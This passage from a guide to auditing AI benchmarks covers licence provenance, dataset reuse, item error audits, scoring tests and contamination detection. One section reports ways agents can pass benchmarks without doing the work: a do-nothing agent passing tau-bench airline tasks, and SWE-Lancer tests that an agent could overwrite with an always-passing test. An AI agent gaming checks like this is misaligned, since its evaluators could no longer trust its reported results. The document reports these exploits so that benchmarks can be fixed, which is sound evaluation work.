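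Hugging Face listed 462 of the datasets as commercially usable, but the auditors confirmed this for only 176 of them, or 38 percent, so relying on the site's label is riskier than the 27 percent suggests. Mahari and colleagues think mislabelling usually happens because contributors mistake the code's licence for the data's.

The company should therefore look carefully at MMLU-Pro's licence. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) gives it as Apache-2.0, which people mostly use for software. Even if MMLU-Pro's makers applied it to the questions, they can license only what they have rights to, and many of the questions began as somebody else's exam practice material.

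The Initiative's later audit went further back. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) traced 3,916 datasets, nearly all of them text, to their original sources, sometimes through a chain of code repositories, websites and papers. They recorded the sources' terms as well as each dataset's licence. Only 25 percent of the text datasets had a non-commercial licence. But 79 percent of the text, measured in tokens (the short chunks of text that models process), was in datasets whose licence was permissive or missing even though at least one source had a non-commercial restriction. A few huge datasets can dominate a token count, so this doesn't mean that 79 percent of datasets have the problem.

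For text, the hidden restriction often came from a company whose model had written some of the data. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid using its models' output to develop competing models. GPT-4-Turbo wrote many of MMLU-Pro's wrong options, so those terms are part of the benchmark's provenance too, although testing a model is different from developing one. Longpre and colleagues treat the enforceability of such terms as an open legal question.

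Both audits cover training data, and the first deliberately left out datasets related to MMLU, so they don't measure how many benchmarks have a missing or mistaken licence. They do show that licence information gets lost when people repackage a dataset without passing on its documentation, and people repackage benchmarks in the same way.

### Datasets borrowed for another task

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how often researchers use a dataset for something other than its original task. They used the catalogue of Papers with Code for 2015 to 2020, which linked papers to datasets and to tasks such as face recognition. For each of 133 tasks, they calculated

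$$\text{adoption} = \frac{\text{papers using other tasks' datasets}}{\text{papers using other tasks' datasets} + \text{papers using this task's datasets}}.$$

In half of the tasks, at least 57.8 percent of dataset use was borrowed. The median was 71.9 percent for computer vision tasks and 27.4 percent for language tasks. Image generation was an extreme case, since only 7.5 percent of its papers used a dataset made for image generation. ImageNet, for example, began as a test of recognising and locating objects, and researchers now regularly use it to judge generated pictures.

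In the median task, 62.5 percent of the different datasets in use had been made for that task, but researchers used them less often than datasets borrowed from other tasks, so a shortage of purpose-built datasets doesn't explain the borrowing. Koch and colleagues point out that researchers have an incentive to use benchmarks that others will recognise, even when a more specific one might be technically better.

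The language figure is probably out of date, because it predates most of today's general-purpose language models. Bean and colleagues measured something different, but the reuse they found among more recent language-model benchmarks suggests that borrowing is now common there as well. Reuse also occurs outside AI benchmarks. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026), a review of research on data from education, found that 116 of 172 open datasets had already appeared elsewhere.

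Borrowing a dataset isn't a fault in itself. Koch and colleagues distinguish adapting a dataset, for instance by adding new labels, from importing it unchanged. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) describes how the makers of First Impressions V2 adapted a dataset by keeping the original video and sound and adding transcripts and an "interview" label for research on explainable machine learning. Someone who adapts a dataset at least has to decide what the new task requires, while someone who imports it unchanged may never consider this, and the documentation will still describe the old purpose.

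Borrowed datasets can also stay in use after they are withdrawn. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) describes a dataset that went offline in June 2019 after a newspaper investigation into privacy violations. Copies and derivatives remained available for download, and researchers kept publishing papers that used them. Someone who checked only a derivative's page might not learn that the original had been withdrawn.

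### Secret test sets

The company could trace MMLU-Pro's questions because the benchmark's makers published them and described where they came from. Publishing test items also makes contamination more likely, so some makers keep theirs private. Outsiders then can't check the items' sources, look for questions copied from an older benchmark, or tell whether the benchmark covers emergencies, so the company would have to trust the makers' description.

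One compromise is to release part of the benchmark. *MMLU-CF* describes a multiple-choice benchmark with a public validation set and a closed test set of similar difficulty and subject mix. Outsiders can trace and inspect the validation questions, and their findings should roughly hold for the test questions if the makers split the questions at random. If the makers chose which questions to publish, the public set may be better than the hidden one.

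MMLU-CF has a private test set, but its questions came from a search across more than 200 billion web pages, so some version of a hidden question may have been public before the benchmark existed. The makers apply three rules meant to reduce such contamination. An outsider can't check how well the rules worked on the test set without the hidden questions and their source pages.

Another answer is a trusted third party that holds the questions and runs the tests, much as DARPA did for the projects it funded. A third party could also audit the origin of a test set that belongs to someone else. Suppose an auditor draws 59 questions at random from a large hidden set, examines the source records, and finds that none came from a public website. If 5 percent or more of the whole set had come from public websites, the chance of this result would be at most

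$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048.$$

The auditor could therefore be about 95 percent confident that the true share is below 5 percent, provided the source records are accurate. The owner could publish a hash of the hidden file before the audit so that others could detect any later change to the questions.

An audit like this would cover only what the auditor thought to check. The company might care more about whether the cases resemble its patients' messages, and it would have to persuade the auditor to check that. It would also need to know who pays the auditor and whether the model's developer has had access to the test questions.

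Running a test can reveal its secret questions to the model's developer. Many developers let outsiders use their models only through the developer's own servers, so testers must send the questions there. A contract can forbid the developer to keep them, but outsiders usually can't check whether the developer has complied.

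## Inspecting the test items and the scoring

In an item audit, an auditor checks individual test items, their reference answers and their scoring for errors. The company with the patient chatbot can audit MMLU-Pro's health questions because they are public. The auditor draws a random sample, solves the items without looking at the reference answers, and investigates every disagreement. The auditor then tests the scoring program on some responses that deserve a mark and some that don't. The auditor also looks for shortcuts, which are ways to get an item right without the ability it is meant to test.

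### What audits of MMLU and GSM8K found

A 2021 study by Northcutt and colleagues found pervasive labelling errors in ten popular benchmarks, as cited by Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts review 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, the source of MMLU-Pro's health questions. The experts checked whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether that option matched the reference answer.

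More than 9 percent of the 5,700 MMLU questions checked had an error. Adjusted for the different sizes of the subjects, the estimate for MMLU as a whole is 6.49 percent. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57 of its 100 questions, including 33 wrong reference answers. Many of the wrong answers were to easy questions, so the likely cause is a program that misread the source textbook.

On virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to joint first when only the 43 sound questions counted. Small differences in score can move a model many places here. Llama had been three points behind the leader, and on 43 questions a single answer separates first place from fifth. On human sexuality, GPT-4 scored 91 percent on all the questions but 43 percent on the sound ones. Faulty questions alone can't explain this gap. Getting 57 percent of the sound questions wrong but only 9 percent of all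 the questions wrong is possible only if at most 16 percent of the questions are sound. Something else must differ between the two scores, perhaps the way a program read the answers.

GSM8K's creators estimated that fewer than 2 percent of its problems had breaking errors. Later annotations used by Truong and colleagues mark 88 of 997 test questions (8.8 percent) as invalid, probably by a broader standard. After GSM8K was revised, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from bottom to second place among the models compared.

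### Random items or suspicious ones

Only a random sample gives an error rate for the whole benchmark. The auditor should choose the sample before looking at any model's answers, as *MisleadQA* (2026) did when it chose 150 items for review.

Auditors can instead start with the items that models get wrong, which finds faults faster. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong reference answers in a high-school statistics exam. This check would have missed any wrong reference answer that more than one model had matched. Corrections found this way also tend to raise scores, because an auditor who looks only at failures never finds a wrong answer that was marked correct.

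Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a more precise signal. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, relates a test taker's ability to their chance of answering an item correctly. For model *m* and item *i*, that chance is

$$P_{im} = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma(a_i(\theta_m - b_i))$$

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The floor *c* allows for guessing. The ceiling *d* is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the reference answer. Land and Bikel fit each item twice, with *d* set to 1 and then to 0, and flag the item if 0 fits better. In a flagged item, stronger models tend to move away from the reference answer.

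They tried this on seven benchmarks with 114 models. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95 percent had wrong reference answers, according to labels that GPT-5.4 compiled from several models' judgements. Among all 874 flagged items, 81 percent were wrong or had no single best answer, compared with 3 percent of the roughly 18,300 unflagged items. That is about 710 bad items among the flagged and 550 among the unflagged, so reviewing only the flagged items would miss roughly four in ten of the bad ones.

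Truong and colleagues' method also looks for unusual patterns of right and wrong answers. In the best case, experts confirmed that 84 percent of the questions it flagged were faulty. The method assumes that a benchmark measures a single ability, so it may flag a sound question that tests a different skill. The patient chatbot's company should therefore be careful about dropping flagged questions. One about chest pain may test caution while the questions around it test specialist knowledge, and dropping it would remove something the company needs to test.

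### Experts or models as reviewers

A reviewer who sees the reference answer first can easily become convinced that it is right. In the audit for *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), three reviewers independently judged 400 random items, with the reference decisions hidden, before discussing any disagreements. However, they assumed that the original labels for the source cases were correct. The *MisleadQA* reviewers made a similar assumption about source facts, so their result of one faulty item in 150 doesn't account for errors in those facts.

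Expert review is expensive, and experts can disagree about whether a question has an error. Gema and colleagues measured their agreement in five MMLU subjects, using a scale that corrects for chance. It ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 1.0, or perfect agreement, in formal logic. Reviews may also be rushed. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the original reviewers of that benchmark, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check accuracy fully. If a benchmark's documentation says only "reviewed by experts", the review could have been like that or much more careful.

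*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later review of the same exam, confirmed 668 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the repairs. Some of that rise may come from the method, because the reviewers consulted models' answers when deciding what was wrong. A repair that favoured those answers would raise scores even if it was mistaken.

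Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* that benchmark creators treat their own choices as self-evident and forget to write them down. The researchers had AI models compare each task's instructions with its reference solution, scoring script and software setup. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, this turned up 12 faults that several rounds of human review had missed, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. One task asked for molecules in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, but the scoring script checked for the drug name "Foscarnet".

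Models have become much better at finding faults in benchmarks. In 2024, Gema and colleagues concluded that the models they tried were too unreliable to find MMLU's errors. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Bianchi and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The audit reported major faults in 25.7 percent of all tasks and 41.5 percent of the medical ones. When people checked 56 of the major findings, they fully agreed with 73 percent and at least partly agreed with 91 percent. In a separate test, an earlier model found 14 of 21 faults that one benchmark's maintainers had independently fixed.

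A model reviewer therefore raises false alarms and misses real faults, and it may share misconceptions with the models under test. The company could use one to flag possible problems for a clinician to judge. If a program produced the reference answers, the reviewer also needs to solve the items by a different method. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces errors that stayed hidden because the processes that generated and checked the answers contained the same mistake.

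### Six faulty items in a hundred

Say the company's clinicians check 100 random questions and find six faulty. The estimate is 6 percent, but another sample of 100 might have contained three or ten. A common formula for the 95 percent confidence interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

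With $\hat{p}$ = 0.06, *n* = 100 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from 2.8 to 12.5 percent. In a benchmark of 1,000 questions, that is 28 to 125 faulty ones. Finding 24 faults in a sample of 400 would narrow the interval to between 4.1 and 8.8 percent.

The interval allows for luck in the draw but not for the reviewers' own mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for people's errors in marking models' answers, and the same algebra works for faulty items. If reviewers catch a share *s* of the faulty items and wrongly fault a share *a* of the sound ones, they will report a rate *r*, and the true rate *p* is

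$$p = \frac{r - a}{s - a}.$$

If the clinicians catch 90 percent of the faulty questions and wrongly flag 2 percent of the sound ones, a reported fault rate of 6 percent implies a true rate of about 4.5 percent. If they wrongly flag 5 percent of the sound ones, the true rate is only about 1.2 percent, and most of the six questions they reported as faulty are sound. Each reported fault is therefore worth checking again.

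An audit also provides weaker evidence when its items are related. Reviewers for *VeRA* (2026) checked 209 machine-generated variants of math problems and found no errors, which gives a 95 percent upper bound on the error rate of 1 − 0.05<sup>1/209</sup>, or 1.4 percent. But variants from the same family share a program that calculates the answer, so one bug could make all their answers wrong. Counting each of the 149 families once raises the bound to 2.0 percent.

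### A two-point difference between models

Now take two models that score 82 and 80 percent on 1,000 questions. Model A alone is right on 60 of them, and model B alone is right on 40. The sampling margin on the gap is

$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{(60 + 40) - (60 - 40)^2/1000}}{1000} \approx 0.020,$$

or 2.0 points either way, so the gap barely differs from zero even if every question is sound.

If a share *p* of the questions is faulty, the observed gap is a mixture:

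$$d = (1-p)\,d_{\text{sound}} + p\,d_{\text{faulty}}$$

If 60 questions are faulty and both models match the faulty reference answers equally often, the gap on the sound questions is 2.1 points, almost unchanged. If A instead matches 40 of the faulty answers and B matches 20, the models are tied on the sound questions.

A difference that large can happen. Land and Bikel found that one reward model (a model that rates other models' answers) agreed with wrong reference answers 78 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for its peers. With 6 percent of items faulty, a 40-point difference on those items produces a 2.4-point difference on the whole test, which is more than A's lead. At the two ends of the company's confidence interval for the share of faulty items, the difference would be 1.1 or 5.0 points.

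For a comparison like this, checking only the questions on which the two models chose different options is better than checking a random sample, because models that choose the same option get the same mark whatever the reference answer is. The questions to check are the 100 above plus any on which the models gave different wrong answers. The clinicians should check them without knowing which model chose which option. This won't give an error rate for the benchmark, but it will show whether A's lead depends on wrong reference answers.

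### Testing the scoring program

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score once a program has found the chosen option, but the program can fail at that step. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, discovered that their own program could find the chosen option in only 44 percent of one model's answers to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The program marked the rest wrong, and this couldn't be seen from the final score. An auditor should always count the answers in which the program couldn't find a chosen option.

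Free-text answers need more tests. Imagine that the company writes its own item whose reference answer is "call an ambulance". It could try these responses:

| Response | Mark it deserves | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| "Call an ambulance." | Right | The program is broken |
| "Ring 999 now." | Right | It accepts only one wording |
| "Don't call an ambulance." | Wrong | It looks for a phrase and ignores "don't" |
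| "Rest, see a pharmacist, see a doctor or call an ambulance." | Wrong | It rewards listing every option |
| A blank response | Wrong | It rewards doing nothing |

Several of these faults have occurred in well-known benchmarks for AI agents. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers outcome validity, task validity and reporting. Outcome validity means that a pass shows the agent did the task. Task validity means that an agent can do the task if, and only if, it has the ability under test. Reporting includes whether a benchmark's makers disclose its weaknesses. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues checked, seven failed on outcome validity, seven on task validity, and all ten had limitations in their reporting.

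In τ-bench, an agent handles customer requests, and some of the airline requests are impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The scoring program passes the agent on these if the database stays unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38 percent of the airline tasks, more than the 35 percent scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password. It could score 100 percent without doing any of the jobs by substituting a test that always passes.

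KernelBench tests programs for graphics chips by running them on random numbers, but it doesn't vary the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Some faulty programs passed, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the share of programs counted as correct by about 31 percentage points. Coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench have the same weakness when their tests miss a bad fix.

Scoring can also be too harsh, and it can become less accurate over time. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer software, including a web browser. Some of the websites used in its tasks changed after its release, which broke 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks and lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points. The original documentation couldn't have recorded this fault, because the websites hadn't changed yet.

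### Shortcuts and badly written questions

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, present a tool that uses AI models to check multiple-choice questions for three flaws: copies of the question online, shortcuts in the answer options, and breaches of 19 rules that educators use when writing exams. The rules include having one right answer, plausible wrong options and a clearly worded question.

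BenchMarker looks for shortcuts by having three models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. Given the options styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model might choose the soda can because the can is the only drink, or because the model infers that the question is about recycling. BenchMarker counts a correct answer as a shortcut only if the guessed question differs from the real one. On TruthfulQA, models could answer 83 percent of the questions from the options alone, but only 6 percent met this stricter definition.

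Balepur and colleagues compared the judges with 8,042 human labels. Of these, 4,123 already existed and covered the writing rules on student exams. One researcher added the rest, and a second checked a sample of them and agreed more than 80 percent of the time. The best judge of shortcuts agreed with the human label in 82 percent of cases, and so did the best overall judge of writing errors in AI benchmarks.

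The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that never reported a writing error would have agreed 74 percent of the time. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) makes a similar point using F1, which combines the share of flaws found with the share of reported flaws that are real. For writing errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.66 on AI benchmarks but only 0.39 on student exams.

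Balepur and colleagues then ran the tool on up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. Questions from student exams broke fewer writing rules than those written by crowdworkers or generated by models. In HellaSwag, a test of common sense with model-written options, every sampled question broke at least two rules. Across all the benchmarks, ten models averaged 75 percent on questions that broke two or more rules and 83 percent on the rest.

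Removing the badly written questions moved some models up to two places in the ranking, more than removing the same number at random did. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first. But this removed all of HellaSwag and much of the other crowdsourced material, so the remaining questions also covered different subjects. The new ranking may partly reflect which models do better on exam questions.

For the patient chatbot's company, the comparison between MMLU and MMLU-Pro matters most. BenchMarker reported more than one right answer in 10 percent of MMLU questions and 22 percent of MMLU-Pro questions. In one MMLU-Pro question, the right answer was "zero" and a model had added the option "does not change", which meant the same thing. The 10 percent for MMLU is higher than the experts' estimate for all its errors combined, so the judge probably raises false alarms or applies a stricter standard.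 The increase from MMLU to MMLU-Pro is more believable than either percentage, and it gives the clinicians a good reason to look for second right answers.

Models can't yet reliably fix flawed test questions. Balepur and colleagues had three models rewrite TruthfulQA questions, and the share with at least two writing errors fell from 97 percent to between 64 and 68 percent. But more than half of the rewritten questions had a new error.

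### "Here is a 7 sentence abstract"

Some shortcuts are visible only when someone reads many items together. DetectRL is a benchmark for programs that try to tell AI-written text from human writing. Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, noticed that many of its AI-written texts still included the chatbot's opening remarks. They built search patterns from what they saw and found such remarks, or refusals to do the task, in 98.5 percent of the texts by Claude-instant but in fewer than 300 of ChatGPT's texts. To their knowledge, neither DetectRL's original paper nor later work had reported the problem.

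Dingfelder and Riess trained a detector on the Claude texts, then put "Here is a 7 sentence abstract for the provided article title:" in front of 560 human-written texts. The detector labelled 492 of them as AI-written. After they cleaned the training data and retrained the detector, it mislabelled only 16. A datasheet could have correctly listed the four models, the prompts and the number of texts without revealing any of this.

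The effect on DetectRL's published scores is less clear. A detector trained on uncleaned abstracts did about equally well on cleaned and uncleaned texts from other subjects, so it had learned more than the opening remarks. Dingfelder and Riess haven't rerun the whole benchmark on the cleaned data. But they have shown that a high score on the original data is poor evidence that a detector can withstand someone adding or deleting a sentence.

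### Correct items that test the wrong thing

Suppose the clinicians correct every MMLU-Pro health question, remove the second right answers and find no shortcuts. The questions still wouldn't require a model to ask a patient whether the pain has spread to their arm. The audit would make the score a better measure of how well a model answers exam questions, but the score wouldn't show how well the model advises patients.

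## Checking whether a model has already seen the test

A test with correct answers and fair scoring still gives a misleading score if the model learned the answers in training. This depends on the model's training data as well as the benchmark, so the same test can be contaminated for some models and not others. MMLU-Pro came out in 2024, so a model whose training data ended in 2023 can't have learned from the benchmark's own files, though its training data may have included the older MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro reuses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives June 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff, so its training data could have included both.

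A benchmark card's claim that no model has seen the items can soon go out of date. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how new benchmarks quickly spread to other repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets, where developers' web crawlers can pick them up. A statement about contamination should therefore accompany a particular model's score.

### What the model may have seen

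The most obvious kind of contamination is a verbatim copy of a test item in the training data. A paraphrase is harder to recognise. For example, one task in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, is to write a function that turns a list of lists into a single list. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found a function that does the same job, with different wording and code, in the published training data of the model Olmo 3.

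A model's training data can also contain the answer to a test item without containing the item. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of an item in which a model must predict which gene causes a disease, using only evidence from before the discovery. If the training data includes the discovery, the model can recall the gene instead of predicting it. This can happen even if the item was written after the model was trained.

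Finally, the model may have read the material a test item was based on, even if the item itself never leaked. For example, Angulo and colleagues describe a private genetics benchmark built from published case reports that are on the web.

Whether related material is a problem depends on the intended use. The company wants the patient chatbot to know the warning signs of a heart attack, so it is fine if the chatbot learned them from a textbook. But if it learned that the answer to a certain practice question is C, the score is misleading. Angulo and colleagues similarly treat prior access as contamination when it lets a model reach the score without the ability in question. In their view, keeping a test set private prevents contamination through copies and paraphrases of the items, but not through other routes.

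In one of those routes, the model gets the answers during the test. An AI agent with web access may look them up, or find them in files that someone left in the test environment. Checking the training data won't catch this, so the evaluator has to read the records of each run.

### What exposure does to a score

Suppose a model has seen a share *c* of the items. If its accuracy is *p* on unseen items and *q* on seen ones, then

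$$\text{observed score} = (1 - c)p + cq.$$

With *c* = 0.2, *p* = 0.60 and *q* = 0.95, the score is

$$0.8 \times 0.60 + 0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.67.$$

The inflation is *c*(*q* − *p*), or 7 points. A rival model that had seen none of the items and got 65 percent right would rank lower, even though it would do better on new questions.

An evaluator who knows only the observed score can't calculate the model's accuracy on unseen items. If *q* is 0.95, a score of 0.67 is consistent with an unseen accuracy of 0.64 if the model has seen a tenth of the items, or 0.48 if it has seen four-tenths. Inflation shrinks as models approach a perfect score. With *p* = 0.95, *q* = 0.99 and the same fifth of the items seen, the inflation is only 0.8 percentage points, but that can still change the order of the leading models.

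*q* isn't always close to 1. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured the effect of exposure directly, using 2,048 small programming tasks that each had four possible answers. Nothing in a task revealed which answer was right, so a model that hadn't seen the answer could only guess. Singh trained two versions of each model, giving each version the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared their results on the same tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by between 3.2 and 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. The gain persisted when Singh reworded the tasks.

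But the exposed versions still got only 28 to 36 percent right, even though the training data repeated each answer dozens of times. Singh ran the models with the added training at less than half strength, so nobody can use these figures to correct scores on another benchmark. They do show that a model can get an item wrong even after training on it many times. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, reports that contamination affected larger models more than smaller ones in a translation test.

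The formula also treats *p* as the accuracy the model would have had without any contamination, which may be wrong. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of the items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Its accuracy rose by 11.5 points on that half and 6.5 points on the other, so the overall score rose by 9 points. If the halves were equally hard to begin with, an evaluator who compared them afterwards would find a gap of 5 points. With that gap and *c* = 0.5, the formula gives an inflation of 2.5 points, much less than the actual rise of 9.

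On MBPP, the comparison would have led to the wrong conclusion, because training on paraphrases of half the problems raised accuracy by 2 points on those problems and by 7 on the rest.

Spiesberger and colleagues doubt that the gain on the unseen half reflects real learning, because the gains mostly didn't extend to related benchmarks. This suggests that the model had learned the style of one particular test. However, the related benchmarks weren't very close to the originals. The one used for the logic puzzles was a set of science questions.

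### Dates and marker strings

The checks for contamination need very different kinds of access.

| Check | What the evaluator needs | What it can miss | What can cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date against training cutoff | Both dates | Items older than the benchmark; related sources | An old benchmark that never entered the training data |
| Marker string | The string, plus the training data or the model | Copies without the string | A page that quotes the string without the items |
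| Text-overlap search | The training data | Paraphrases and translations | Stock phrases and shared passages |
| Token-probability test | The model's probabilities | Items that left only a faint trace | Text that is easy to predict |
| Dataset inference | Usually the probabilities, plus similar items the model hasn't seen | Exposure to small benchmarks | Differences between the two sets of items |
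| Fresh parallel test | The model's answers, and people to write items | Gains that carry over to new items in the same style | New items that are harder than the old ones |

Comparing dates takes very little effort. If the items first appeared after the model's training data ended, the model can't have learned them. The evaluator needs to know when the items themselves first appeared, and may have to trace their sources to find out. The cutoff date usually comes from the developer, and it may not cover data added in later stages of training. The patient chatbot's company can't use this check to rule out contamination from MMLU-Pro for any recent model. An early release date doesn't prove contamination, though, since the developer may have filtered the items out.

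A marker string, or canary, is a long random string that a benchmark's makers put in every file. Developers can search their training data for it and leave out any document that contains it. An evaluator can also give a model the first part of the string and ask for the rest. There are about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible strings of 32 hexadecimal characters, so a model that completes one correctly has almost certainly seen it. But it may have seen the string on a page that discusses the benchmark without including any of the questions. *Evaluation Cards* includes canaries among the mechanisms that an evaluation report should describe.

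Markers are easily lost, because someone who copies a question to a revision website has no reason to copy the marker with it. They also can't protect questions that were public before the benchmark existed, as many of MMLU's were.

### Searching the training data

An evaluator with access to the training data can search it for the test items, usually by looking for runs of text that appear in both. OpenAI looked for matching sequences of 13 words for GPT-3 and matching strings of 50 characters for GPT-4.

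Spiesberger and colleagues tested how well such filters catch paraphrases. They searched about 260 gigabytes of text, made up of all the data from Olmo 3's later training stages and a 1 percent sample of the data from the first stage. Software picked out the training examples closest in meaning to each test item, and a language model judged whether learning to solve each example would be enough to solve the test item. Examples that met this standard counted as duplicates. Every MBPP problem had at least one, as did 76 percent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates.

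That figure has two limitations. Olmo's developers had already filtered their data, so the duplicates that are easiest to catch may have been removed before the search began. The definition of a duplicate is also broad enough to include standard exercises, such as flattening a list, that a human programmer would have practised too.

At least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic's test set appeared word for word in the data for one of Olmo 3's later training stages. The developers had run their own decontamination but missed the overlap, and they fixed the error after Spiesberger and colleagues found it. Outsiders could catch this mistake only because the training data was public, which is not the case for most commercial models.

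### Reading the model's probabilities

Without the training data, an evaluator can look for traces of it in the model. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. For a passage of *T* tokens, the average loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

A low loss means that the model predicted the passage well, perhaps because it was trained on it. A variant called Min-K% averages the loss over only the least likely tokens, on the theory that an unfamiliar passage will contain a few words with very low probability under the model.

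These tests did poorly when *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) tried them on 11 open models with known training data. It measured how often a dataset the model had seen got a higher contamination score than one it hadn't. The result was 0.585 for average loss and 0.599 for Min-K%, where guessing would give 0.5. A cliché is easy to predict whether or not the model has read that particular copy. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (Sun, Zhan and Gales, 2026) cites evidence that such signals may be much less informative at the scale of a model's initial training.

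A method called CoDeC did much better, at 0.961. It puts other examples from the same dataset in front of a passage and checks whether they make the passage easier to predict. Examples usually help with unfamiliar text, because they show its format and vocabulary. If the model has memorised the text, they help little and can make it harder to predict.

Lau and colleagues adapted this idea for models that output text but not probabilities. On one patent that a model had trained on, the added examples corrected 2 of its predictions and made 11 correct ones wrong. On a newer patent, they corrected 10 and made 1 wrong. The test scored 0.952 across the open models.

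The test didn't work reliably on the commercial models. It requires a model to continue a passage, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead. On three Kimi and DeepSeek models, the results didn't clearly separate datasets the models had probably seen from material published in 2026. Lau and colleagues think this is partly because the newest models already predict common text almost perfectly, so the examples can change few of their predictions.

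Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that later training can also weaken the signals that detection tests rely on. However, the signal mostly survived in the older open models that Lau and colleagues checked.

Asking a model to recite a test item avoids the need for probabilities, but a word-for-word recitation doesn't prove that the model was trained on the item. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points to research in which models produced specific passages word for word that were not in their training data.

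### Comparing a benchmark with unseen items

Dataset inference pools the weak signals from many items. The evaluator calculates several of the scores just described for the suspect items and for similar items that the model has never seen. A statistical test then checks whether the suspect items look more familiar to the model. The result is a *p*-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the model hadn't trained on the suspect items.

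*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested CoDeC and two other methods under realistic conditions. LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect items with real unseen ones. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is for use when no unseen items exist, and has a language model write the comparison text. The 25 models tested had up to 27 billion parameters and included the open Pythia and OLMo 2 families and models specialised in medicine or Polish. The benchmarks included GSM8K, MMLU, two medical exams and DROP, a test of reasoning about paragraphs.

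The methods were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60 percent. Some of the errors were false positives. The developers of OLMo 2 had trained its models on the training questions of GSM8K, but not on GSM8K's test questions or on any part of MMLU or DROP. For all three model sizes, LLM Dataset Inference correctly flagged GSM8K's training questions but also wrongly flagged those of MMLU and DROP.

The likely cause is that the method checked a benchmark's training questions by comparing them with the same benchmark's test questions. The *p*-value is valid only if the two sets differ in nothing except whether the model has seen them. If one set is easier or written in a different style, that difference can look like evidence of training.

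The share of correct results makes the methods look better than they are. Of the 18 OLMo 2 cases, the models had seen the questions in only three. Someone who answered "not seen" every time, without looking at the models, would have been right in 15. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 12, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference in 13 and CoDeC in nine. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference got most of its 13 by rarely flagging anything, and it missed two of the three real exposures. (It couldn't run on GSM8K's test questions because there were too few of them.)

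Benchmarks are too small for Post-Hoc Dataset Inference to work well. When its generator learned from only 2,000 passages, a program could easily tell the comparison text it wrote from the real text. That difference hid any sign that the model had trained on the real text. In a separate test on Pythia models, the method got 12 of 32 results right with this little data, and 23 of 32 when the generator learned from nearly all the available text.

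CoDeC gave similar scores to the training and test portions of the same dataset. This weakness is consistent with its excellent result in Lau and colleagues' study, where the unseen datasets came from later and often different sources. CoDeC seems able to tell whether a model was trained on a type of material, but an evaluator usually needs to know whether it was trained on one particular set of questions.

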